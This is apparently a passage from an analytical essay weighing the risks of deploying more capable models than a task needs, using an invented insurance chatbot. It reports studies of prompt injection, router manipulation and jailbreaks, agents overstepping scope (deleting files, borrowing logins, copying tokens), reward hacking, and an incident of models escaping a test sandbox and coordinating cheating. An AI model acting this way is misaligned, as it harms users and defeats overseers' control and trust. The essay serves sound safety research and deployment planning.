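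Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with capability, measured by GPQA Diamond science questions, was −0.31 and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often as attacks on Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to attack success than its raw capability.

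Within the Claude 4.5 family, the stronger models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. Haiku ran with reasoning on and the other two with it off, but this probably did not cause the trend, because reasoning made Kimi K2 slightly more resistant in a follow-up test.

The follow-up also tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model worked on others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the less robust models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Replacing Opus 4.5 with one of the other models would therefore leave the operator exposed to many of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, as well as to some that don't.

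Studies of open models point in both directions:

- In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), injections in web pages worked on small models 4.2% of the time, on large ones 1.2%, and on medium-sized and closed ones 0.6%. The study warns that a low rate can also mean that the model failed to produce a usable answer.
- *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) partly avoids that problem by comparing models that got at least 90% of ordinary tasks right. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% on one with 14 billion, but only 27.1% on a Llama model with 8 billion.
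- In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which covers models that sort search results, larger models were usually easier to manipulate. The trend was fairly steady for Gemma-3 and irregular for Qwen-3, whose smallest model fell for one kind of attack 99.9% of the time.

The relationship between model size and resistance to manipulation can reverse even within one model family. Larger Gemma-3 models were easier to manipulate when ranking documents, but in Nguyen and colleagues' tests the 27-billion-parameter version resisted better than the 12-billion one. Nobody could predict from these results whether a particular model swap would make Eva safer, so the operator would have to test both models on Eva's own work.

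The set-up around the model also has large effects. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, explicit instructions to ignore planted commands cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Nguyen and colleagues also took 456 attacks that had worked in their own agent program and repeated them in two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 102 worked again. Part of that drop is probably due to chance, since attacks chosen because they worked once often fail on a second try even when nothing changes.

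Chawla, Singh and colleagues, in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, predict that harm from models' mistakes will shrink as models improve, while harm from attackers will persist or grow. The injection results are consistent with harm from attackers persisting, but give little support to the idea that it will grow. In the paper's own study, six models rated 609 computing tasks for the risk of using AI on them, and human experts checked some of the ratings. Most of the raters linked malicious use to every high-risk task and to 12% of low-risk ones. These ratings cannot settle whether a stronger model makes attacks worse, because they only show where the raters expect attacks to matter.

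### Actions beyond the task

A model can also use abilities its task doesn't need without an attacker, by doing more than the user asked. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless requests that tempt an agent to overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing rubbish and the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents they tested deleted the password file.

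Across about 7,500 runs, the program around the model had the largest effect on how often it overstepped. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4–27.7% of runs, while OpenHands, which asks before it continues, did so in 0.2–4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the program. Its capability was the same throughout, so surplus capability cannot explain that spread. Changing the model within one program moved the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. Differences in capability may have contributed to that change, but these results do not show that they did.

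*ScopeBench* (2026) separates ability from restraint more directly. Eight models attempted simulated versions of the break-ins that companies commission to test their own security. Each scenario ran once with no limits, to measure what the model could do, and once with a stated limit on which systems it was allowed to touch. When the models could reach the goal only by breaking that limit, they broke it in 13% to 66% of runs. Models with almost the same ability differed significantly in how well they kept to the limit. *ScopeBench* is a pilot study and describes its results for individual models as provisional.

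Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, found that the model most likely to overstep varied with the situation. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had another model play the user and steer the session towards an opportunity to overstep. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's login, GPT-5.6 Terra to get round a file's write protection, and Kimi K3 to make changes when the user had only asked a question. Average scores for overstepping were 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and they depended more on the situation than on the model. If capability drove overstepping, one would expect the same model to come out worst in most situations, which did not happen.

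Kimi K3 kept bypassing file protection after a written instruction not to, while the other two models stopped completely. All three are strong models, so this looks like a difference in training. The study included no weaker model for comparison.

Dead ends seem to be a common trigger for risky tool use. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models a normal tool and a risky one that the instructions warned against. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, the risky tool was used more when the normal tool failed permanently than when it worked on a second try. Raising the stakes had mixed effects. The models mostly used the normal tool when it was available, so their use of the risky tool was not due to an inability to operate the normal one.

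This risk could apply to weak models as well as strong ones. Strong models are better at finding a way around obstacles, but weak models run into more of them because they fail at more of the work. The experiment does not show which effect is larger, because the researchers broke the tool for every model.

This evidence casts more doubt on the third premise than on the second. Deleting a file, borrowing a login or changing a file's permissions takes almost no skill, so in most of these cases a much weaker model could have done the same damage.

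### Gaming tests

Developers often judge a coding agent by whether its program passes tests. Agents sometimes pass without doing the work, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. The equivalent for Eva would be marking an unresolved inquiry as resolved.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares an agent's score on tests it can see with its score on hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though every model had one. Incompetence could explain some of the gap, since a weak model that isn't trying to cheat may still write brittle code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) checks for specific tricks, such as editing the test file, and also reports that the rate of these tricks fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models.

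Two other studies suggest the opposite. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played the word game Wordle with the answer hidden where they could find it. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated, while Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never did. The models that cheated often took several games to discover the trick, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small open models in a setting that rewarded cheating. On a separate programming test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate rose from 4% to 41%, and Qwen3-8B's reached 17%. The study concludes that larger models and those specialised in coding are more vulnerable, but the models it compares on that test have 7, 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the results provide very little evidence about the effect of size.

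These results make sense if capability has two opposite effects. A stronger model needs to cheat less often because it can do more of the work, but it is also better at finding ways to cheat. Strong models should then cheat less than weak ones on easy tasks with well-hidden shortcuts, and more on impossible tasks. Most of Eva's requests are easy for a large model, so the first effect probably matters more there, though nobody has tested this on support work.

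### How much harm a reached ability can do

The best evidence for the surplus argument is about severity. A model usually answers less well than normal when someone gets past its safeguards. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this loss averaged 33.1% of benchmark performance for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. In percentage points, Haiku lost 20.4 and Opus 7.1, so the performance gap between them was about 13 points wider with the safeguards broken than with them intact.

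A wider gap matters only if it lets someone do something new. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington research institute, describes a harmful outcome as a gate and a person's skills, money, equipment and contacts as a ladder. AI can add rungs to the ladder. In those terms, the third premise holds for a particular person and harm when

r + c_k(sufficient) < g ≤ r + c_k(large)

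where r is what the person already has, c_k is what each model adds, and g is the height of the gate. (Real resources do not add up this neatly, but the comparison is the right one.) If both models get the person to the gate, or neither does, the large model's surplus makes no difference to whether the harm is possible. It could still make the harm faster, larger or harder to detect.

Whether the condition holds can depend on the person. Detailed laboratory advice may be useless to a novice with no laboratory, unnecessary for an expert, and decisive for a trained biologist who lacks one technique.

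### Measuring abilities that the tasks never exercise

Eva's transcripts contain nothing about virology, so c_k has to come from tests outside the deployment. AI developers run such tests on their strongest models before release. They start from a threat, such as a novice trying to make a biological weapon, and work backwards to the abilities that person would need. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three common types of test.

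A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe. It is quick, and consistently lower scores are some evidence that the new model is no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill, such as carrying out laboratory procedures, that experts believe most people lack and would need to cause serious harm. In a threat simulation, people work through a harmless imitation of the real steps, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model improves their success.

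The results depend heavily on how much of the task a test includes. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean about one in three succeeded with the model. But a laboratory trial with 153 people found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing the whole procedure, so writing a plan is only one of the obstacles. Today's models are much stronger than those in the trial, so its result offers little reassurance about them.

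These assessments use the wrong baseline for measuring surplus. They usually measure what a model adds to the tools people already have, but Eva's operator needs to know what the large model adds to the sufficient one. Suppose 10% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 30% with the sufficient model and 34% with the large one. The large model gives an uplift of 24 percentage points, but switching to the sufficient model would remove only four of them. Measuring that difference would require a third group of participants who use the sufficient model.

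Developers also often test models without the safeguards that apply to customers, and always outside any particular deployment, so the results probably overstate what anyone could obtain through Eva's chat window.

### OpenAI's incident reports

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment. According to CSIS, they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. One timeline CSIS cites begins weeks earlier, when models in training were mistakenly given impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI closed the immediate gaps and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their means of communication.

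This incident is the most dramatic evidence that capable models can use abilities nobody wanted them to use, but it fits the surplus argument badly. The models' task was hacking, so the deployment did use the ability, and a weaker model could not have replaced them because the test was of what these models could do. The incident does support the third premise, because a model that could not find and exploit an unknown flaw would probably have stayed inside the test environment, however strongly its training had encouraged it to cheat.

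In a less dramatic case, closer to ordinary work, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it, according to Lim and Neo's summary of OpenAI's report. A weaker model may well have been able to do this task, but it could also have copied the tokens, since that is easy. Whether it would have done so depends on its training and on how it reacts to a stalled job.

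Incident reports can show that a behavior is possible and suggest what to test, but they don't show how often it happens, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. They also have no comparison group. OpenAI found its cases by monitoring its own internal traffic, presumably much of it on recent, powerful models, so strong models would dominate the reports even if weak ones overstepped just as often. OpenAI could test whether a weaker model that was still sufficient for the task would have acted differently by replaying each situation with it many times.

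### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the expected harm added by using a given model in place of the sufficient one, all else equal. For attacks, it can be written as

marginal risk = A × (p_L × S_L − p_M × S_M)

where A is the number of attacks, p is the chance that an attack succeeds, and S is the average harm when one does. L stands for the large model and M for the medium one, which is sufficient here. The second premise is mostly about p and the third mostly about S. Harm that a model does on its own initiative would need a similar term, with opportunities to overstep in place of attacks.

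In an invented example, Eva's operator expects a million requests, 10 of them attacks, and a successful attack costs $1 million whichever model is in use. Attacks succeed 5% of the time against the large model and 2% of the time against the medium one. Expected harm is 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $500,000 with the large model and $200,000 with the medium one, so the marginal risk is $300,000.

The large model also solves 950,000 requests, compared with 900,000 for the medium model. If each solved request is worth $4, the extra 50,000 are worth $200,000, which is less than the added harm, so the operator should prefer the medium model. But if attacks on the medium model succeed 6% of the time, its expected harm is $600,000, and the large model is both safer and more useful.

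| | Large model (5%) | Medium model (2%) | Medium model (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of solved requests | $3.8 million | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Expected harm from attacks | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Net value | $3.3 million | $3.4 million | $3.0 million |

The large model is the better choice if its failure rate is no more than two percentage points above the medium model's. In the injection studies, differences between models were often larger than that, with the larger model sometimes failing more and sometimes less, so either model could plausibly be the better choice here.

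Severity can reverse the answer again. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against the large model and 6% against the medium one. Suppose also that a successful attack does $10 million of damage with the large model but only $100,000 with the medium one, because the medium model can't complete the more ambitious attacks. Expected harm per attempt is then $100,000 for the large model and $6,000 for the medium one, so a study that reports only success rates would wrongly rank the medium model as riskier.

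The operator could not learn these rates by waiting for incidents. With 10 attacks and a 5% success rate, there is a 60% chance that none succeeds. At a 2% success rate, the chance is 82%. The operator would probably see no successful attacks in 10 attempts with either model, so comparing them requires hundreds of deliberate test attacks.

### Pricing ordinary failures and capping severe ones

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, extend this kind of accounting to everything a deployed system does. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, which they define as

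RADE = U − λC

U is the value of the requests the system completes correctly, C is the system's cost, and λ converts cost into the same units as value. When both are in dollars, λ is 1. C includes the cost of running the model, retries, human review, and expected failures. To get the expected cost of failures, multiply the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it does, then add the results. The net values in the table are RADE scores for a system whose only cost is successful attacks. If the large model also cost 10 cents more per request to run, its score would fall by another $100,000.

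The formula has no term for surplus capability. An ability that Eva's customers never use lowers the score only if it makes the model more expensive to run or makes some failure more likely or more damaging. An ability that helps the model recognise attacks raises the score, even if no customer asks for it.

Abbas and colleagues set a fixed limit on the probability of some harms, such as a severe clinical error or the exposure of sensitive personal data, instead of putting a price on them. A system that exceeds the limit is unacceptable however much value it delivers. Suppose a successful attack on Eva exposes customers' medical records, and the limit is 0.3 successful attacks per million requests. With the large model, 0.5 attacks per million requests would succeed, so it would fail. With the medium model, 0.2 would succeed and it would pass, but if attacks succeed against it 6% of the time,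 the figure would be 0.6 and it would fail too. Neither model would then be acceptable, and the operator would have to change something other than the model.

Abbas and colleagues report no experiments with their conceptual framework. Its results depend on the prices and limits entered. In Eva's case, raising the damage per successful attack from $1 million to $3 million would triple the marginal risk to $900,000, even if neither model changed. Abbas and colleagues point out that an operator has an interest in setting the damage low and the limits loose. They would count harm to customers and third parties as well as the operator's own costs, and would not let the operator set the figures alone.

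## Arguments that surplus capability is harmless or useful

The case against surplus capability depends on all four of its premises: the tasks never use the ability, someone can still access it, that access allows harm that the sufficient model could not do, and removing the ability has no downside for the deployment. Anyone who wants to keep a large model needs to refute only one. People have tried to do so by arguing that idle capability is a reserve, that it protects the deployment, that permissions matter more, that attackers have other models to use, and that fitting models to tasks is itself expensive.

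### Capability held in reserve

Hard requests may be rare, but the operator of Eva, the insurance assistant, still has to answer them. In the invented three-model example, the large model was oversized for most requests but was the only one that met the floor. If nobody can tell which requests are hard until a model has tried them, it is safest to send every request to the large model. On this view, the first premise is false because the tasks do use the ability, though rarely.

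Routers are the obvious way to spot hard requests in advance, but so far they are bad at it. Across the five benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used, the best router finished 10.6 to 29.4 points behind the oracle, which chooses with hindsight. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, comparing each with a router that chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 in proportions that cost the same. No commercial router beat the random one, and the worst was 10.5 points behind. The highest score for how closely a router's choices followed the difficulty of the questions was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one.

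Part of the explanation is that a stronger model helps most on moderately hard requests. Suppose two models follow the logistic curve used earlier and have abilities of 3 and 1. At difficulty 2, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time, so using the stronger one adds 46 points. At difficulty 5, they succeed 12% and 2% of the time, so it adds only 10 points. A developer who tunes a router for accuracy per dollar will therefore leave the hardest requests with the weak model. This also weakens the reserve argument a little, because the reserve is often too small to help on the hardest requests. When Wang, White and colleagues sent a fifth of their questions to the strong model, choosing the second-hardest fifth gave 6.3 points more accuracy than choosing the hardest.

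Escalation on demand avoids the need for a forecast. The small model starts every task and hands over when it gets into trouble, by which time there is more to go on than the wording of the request. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built such a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They first ran the weak agent on practice tasks and stored its internal activity, labelled by whether the work succeeded. During a new task, their program compares the agent's current activity with both sets:

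u = (distance to past successes)² − (distance to past failures)²

A high u means the agent's state resembles its past failures. When u exceeds a set threshold, Claude Opus 5 takes over. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weak agent, the system completed 73.7% of tasks at $0.41 each. Opus 5 alone completed 72.9% at $0.51, and the weak agent alone completed 37.4%.

That is good evidence that a system can start with a weak model and lose nothing, but Opus 5 was involved in every task. It planned each task at the start and checked progress along the way, and the system handed 64% of tasks over to it. When the weak agent did not monitor Opus 5 after the handover, the system completed only 67.9% of tasks.

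The warning signal was also only moderately accurate. With Nvidia's Nemotron-3 as the weak agent, its AUROC was 0.75 at the start of a task and 0.61 during it, where 0.5 is chance. Suppose 5% of Eva's requests need the large model and the operator wants to catch 80% of them. If the scores of easy and hard requests form two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would also flag about 46% of the easy requests. The large model would then handle about 47% of the traffic, and the small model would still answer 20% of the hard requests.

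Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a simpler product, in which Haiku or Sonnet, when stuck, can consult Opus. Opus returns a short plan or correction and never calls tools or writes to the user. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor.

Escalating hard tasks from a small model to a larger one only works if the small model can detect when it is stuck. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a test in which a junior model solved 62.3% of 257 programming tasks and a senior one solved 80.9%. As the share of confident mistakes grew, the junior model escalated less often, although it needed more help.

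DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule that an assistant should follow. If asking a person costs c_l and a wrong answer costs c_w, it should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least

1 − c_l / c_w

If a staff member's time costs Eva's operator $5 per question and a wrong answer costs $50, Eva should answer alone only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded decisions such as loan approvals. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its chance of being right passed 53%, while the threshold for the smaller GPT-5-nano was 91%. In the Qwen family the larger model was more cautious, so size did not predict caution. Models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

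An operator can correct much of this. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini what mistakes cost and let it reason for longer, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. But they also gave it an estimate of how reliable its information was, which Eva would rarely have. A handover would also come too late if Eva had already sent a customer the wrong premium.

The reserve argument therefore holds for abilities that some requests use, such as reasoning about policy clauses. It justifies keeping a strong model available, and if the small model's mistakes are hard to detect, it may justify using the strong model for every request. It doesn't apply to virology, because even the hardest insurance question doesn't require any.

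### Abilities that protect the deployment

A job description leaves out much of what a careful worker does. Eva's nominal task is to read messages and look things up, but a customer may write "my car" when the policy covers two cars, or claim that a manager has already approved a discount. Noticing either problem takes more ability than answering an ordinary request. An operator who rated only ordinary requests would count that ability as surplus and would discover its use only after removing it. This is an argument against the fourth premise.

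Some evidence supports this argument. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tests how models handle unclear requests over several turns, and reports that larger models consistently outperformed smaller ones, with the gap growing as conversations went on. In the metro-kiosk test, the frontier models' clearest advantage was in handling adversarial passengers. The injection studies support the argument less, since a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance to injection.

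A model can also notice a problem without acting on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incomplete instructions, how often an agent asked for clarification depended more on the scaffold (the software around the model) than on the model itself. The standard deviation of that rate was 7.4 percentage points across scaffolds and 3.9 across models. An operator who wants Eva to ask which car the customer means may therefore get better results by changing the scaffold than by buying a stronger model.

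A weaker second model can supply some of the protection. In the LEASH system, the weak agent keeps monitoring after Opus 5 takes over a task, and its warnings make Opus 5 reconsider its next action. The weak agent raised warnings on 31 tasks. Opus 5 working alone completed 52% of those, compared with 75% of the other escalated tasks, so the tasks that drew warnings were harder for the stronger model. The full system completed 20 of the 31, and a version without the monitoring completed 15. That is a difference of only five tasks, and Wang, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated its cause.

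At its strongest, the argument covers only protective abilities, and only up to the level at which they protect. Knowing how to rescue a failed virus culture does not help Eva see through a false claim about a discount. Some abilities complicate the argument because they help with both defense and attack. A model that knows how attackers hide commands in a file is better able to both spot and write such commands.

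The operator can deal with most of this by including ambiguous and hostile messages in the requests it uses to test the quality floor. The ability to handle them then counts as part of what the task demands, so some of the apparent surplus disappears, and protection is no longer a reason to keep the rest.

### What the deployment permits

Harmful actions usually need a tool. Eva can call only one function, which returns a price, so even if its model could hack better than any person, it would have no access to a system it could attack. On this view, an operator can make the second premise false by tightening permissions, without changing the model.

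Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply least privilege to the tools an agent sees. An agent summarising an email doesn't need tools to send or delete one. If it has those tools while it reads a message from an attacker, only the model's judgement prevents their use. Iyer and Babu's program shows a risky tool only when the task needs it next and a trusted step has authorised it. If no trusted step can authorise the tool, the program withholds it and asks for a person.

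The test used 80 tasks, with three versions of a planted instruction for each, and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. An earlier filter showed tools that were useful for the next step, whether or not anyone had authorised them. With that filter, every model made the attacker's call in 25% of trials. With the authorisation rule, no model made that call, and all seven still completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool.

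The test's design made identical results from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4 likely, so those results are weak evidence that permissions matter and ability doesn't. The earlier filter exposed the dangerous tool on exactly a quarter of the tasks. Where the software allowed it, the test also forced the model to pick a tool from a very short list, which left little opportunity to show better judgement.

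Iyer and Babu point out that the rule fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation. In their benchmark, reading an email is enough to confirm the recipient of a reply, which is safe only if the confirmation comes from verified details and never from the text of the message. The method also does not stop the model from misusing a properly authorised tool or entering the wrong amount.

Voroshilov (2026) makes a bolder claim in *Intent Drift at SME Scale: Deployment Practice, Not Model Capability, Determines Agentic Compliance*. Voroshilov simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and gave an agent six tools, including a contact search and email. The agent's task was to send clients their quarterly update, and only 14 of the 415 invented people in the database were eligible to receive it. A simulated manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients,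 without naming an ineligible group or lifting a rule.

In one version, the agent's instructions said that the email could go only to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing. In a second, they said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". A third version kept the vague instructions but added four controls: a statement of purpose in every turn, a search tool that rejected queries outside that purpose, a log, and a check before each email.

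| Set-up | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that contacted ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Conditions left out, four controls added | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

If stating the conditions made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 13 would occur by chance in about one in 400 experiments. Voroshilov's abstract gives two breaches instead of four, but that figure comes from an easier test with three messages. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people. The abstract states that 94% of them had no demonstrable consent, but the paper's own count is 131, or about 60%. Roughly 94% were ineligible for one reason or another.

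The experiment does not support the paper's subtitle, because every run in the main comparison used the same DeepSeek model. The only two runs of a second model, GPT-4o, both used the vague instructions and hit the step limit. Comparing deployment practice with capability would require running weak and strong models under both sets of instructions. Voroshilov also claims that each control is sufficient on its own, but no run used the restricted search tool alone.

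The study is also limited to one invented firm and one task. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages and scored the results alone, and the paper discloses a commercial interest in AI governance advice. Voroshilov calls the study an existence proof, not an estimate of how often agents breach the rules, which seems right.

The experiment is useful as an existence proof. The same model behaved very differently depending on a sentence in its instructions, so a firm can create or remove a lot of risk without changing its model. The experiment is also evidence against relying on a model's ability for protection. When the conditions were stated, the agent cited privacy law that nobody had shown it and argued with the manager. When they were missing, it emailed ineligible people, though it presumably knew the same law. Written instructions were not enough either, since four runs still broke them.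 Only the versions with enforced controls had no breaches.

Operators can also control how closely an agent is supervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A user in the operator role directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer mostly watches. A simple program that runs calculations in the background all day has more autonomy than a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action. An insurer could therefore keep Opus 5.5 and require a person to approve anything Eva does beyond producing a quote.

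Permissions limit what a model can say much less than what it can do. If Eva's model can explain laboratory work with viruses, it can do so in the chat window without any tools. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay, argues that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, but it makes an exception for content that is harmful in itself. Dangerous technical advice falls somewhere in between, because a person still has to act on it. A filter on Eva's replies would help, but less reliably than removing a tool, because the filter has to judge each message and can get it wrong.

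People also set permissions too broadly, or loosen them over time, as some experienced Claude Code users seem to do by switching to automatic approval. A command line counts as one tool on a list but lets an agent do almost anything on the computer. Strong models may get past limits that would stop a weaker one, as OpenAI's models did when they used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment. The argument largely undercuts the second premise for harmful actions by a chatbot with one narrow tool. It weakens the premise much less for a coding agent, and hardly at all where the harm is in what the model says.

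### Attackers with other models

Taking a dangerous ability away from Eva prevents nothing if an attacker can get it elsewhere, and someone who wants help with a virus has no particular reason to ask a car insurer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, because users can retrain them or delete the code that blocks harmful requests. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks.

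This changes the baseline in the third premise. The earlier condition compared the large model with the sufficient one. With an open model available, it becomes

r + max(c_k(sufficient), c_k(open)) < g ≤ r + c_k(large)

where r is what the person already has, g is the level needed to do the harm, and each c_k is what a model adds. Suppose r is 4, g is 10, and the sufficient model adds 2, an open model 5 and the large model 7. The person reaches 6 with the sufficient model, 9 with the open one and 11 with the large one, so the large model still makes the difference. When a new open model adds 6, the person reaches 10 without the large model, and its surplus no longer decides the outcome. The answer therefore depends on the particular ability and on the date.

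Open models have not always been full substitutes for closed ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI tuned its open model gpt-oss for harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become. The tuning improved the model's abilities, especially in biology, but on average it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model.

Comparing a strong model with a weak one is harder when people can combine them. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into parts. They gave the difficult parts that looked harmless to a strong, well-guarded model, and the easy parts that looked harmful to a weaker model that was less likely to refuse. The combination produced harmful results at much higher rates than either model alone. People sometimes cite this to show that restricting one model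 is pointless, but it also shows that the weak model was not a full substitute, because it needed the strong model for the difficult parts.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on harmless-looking answers from a safeguarded frontier model could close about 40% of the gap in dangerous ability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model, and that answers from stronger frontier models helped more. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) also reports evidence that partial answers from stronger models are more useful when combined than those from weaker models.

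These results give companies that build frontier models a reason to worry about surplus capability. Eva's operator has much less reason to worry, because an attacker can get the innocent-looking answers by subscribing to any public assistant. Weakening Eva alone would make almost no difference to such an attacker. Even if every business weakened its assistant, the difference might still be small as long as frontier models stayed on general sale.

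Attackers can also raise a weak model's capability by adding computation or specialised data. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that runs a model many times and combines the results, which brought a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model level with o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Specialised data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation. Choosing a small model therefore doesn't permanently limit what someone could do with it, although customers who can only type into Eva's chat window can't add tools or computation.

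The same methods also work on strong models, sometimes better than on weak ones. Goemans and colleagues argue that simple additions help less as models improve, while elaborate systems of agents and tools can help more. Tools could therefore narrow the gap between a weak model and a strong one on some jobs and widen it on others.

The substitution argument doesn't apply to attacks that depend on the deployment itself. Someone who wants the insurer's customer records needs the access Eva has, which a copy of Kimi on a home computer lacks. The argument also doesn't apply when a model oversteps without any attacker. It can therefore refute the third premise for knowledge that is available elsewhere, but not for harm done through Eva's own tools and data.

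### The cost of fitting models to tasks

Removing surplus capability always costs something, whereas the fourth premise requires it to be free. If marking one answer takes a staff member two minutes, a test of 300 requests takes ten hours per model. An operator who tests three candidates for each of four releases a year spends 120 hours, or $4,800 at $40 an hour. Each candidate also needs its own security tests, because resistance to injection varied so much within model families. One large model used for everything would need testing only once per release.

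Whether that matters depends on the stakes. In the earlier invented example, the large model's marginal risk was $300,000, far more than the $4,800 that testing would cost. For a chatbot that gives out opening hours and has no access to anything, testing could cost more than any damage the surplus could plausibly cause.

Maintaining more models costs more, but an operator doesn't need many. Wang, White and colleagues found that two or three well-chosen models came close to the best accuracy that routing by difficulty could achieve at a given cost. Most commercial routers offered far more models, including many that were worse value than the best two. An operator who replaces one large model with one small one has no more models to maintain than before and needs no router.

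Routers bring a new weakness, because an attacker can try to influence which model answers. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes messages that push a request to a more expensive model to run up the bill, to a weaker one to worsen the answer, or to one with poorer safeguards. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a cruder attack, in which a user includes an instruction to the router in the message. An attacker could also send many requests over time to bias the records on which the operator retrains the router.

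Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against Eva's large model and 6% against its small one. If the operator sends 70% of requests to the small model, an attacker who can't influence the router succeeds 4.5% of the time. An attacker who can choose the model succeeds 6% of the time by choosing the small one, and can still choose the large one when an attack needs its abilities. Routing can therefore leave the surplus capability available to attackers while adding a model that is easier to attack.

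*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends choosing the model based on information that the application controls, such as the type of task, rather than using a router that reads the user's text and can relax its own rules. Eva could use a menu that sends customers who choose "get a quote" to the small model and those who choose "ask about my policy" to the large one. A customer could still pick the wrong option on purpose, but nothing they typed after choosing "get a quote" could switch them to the large model.

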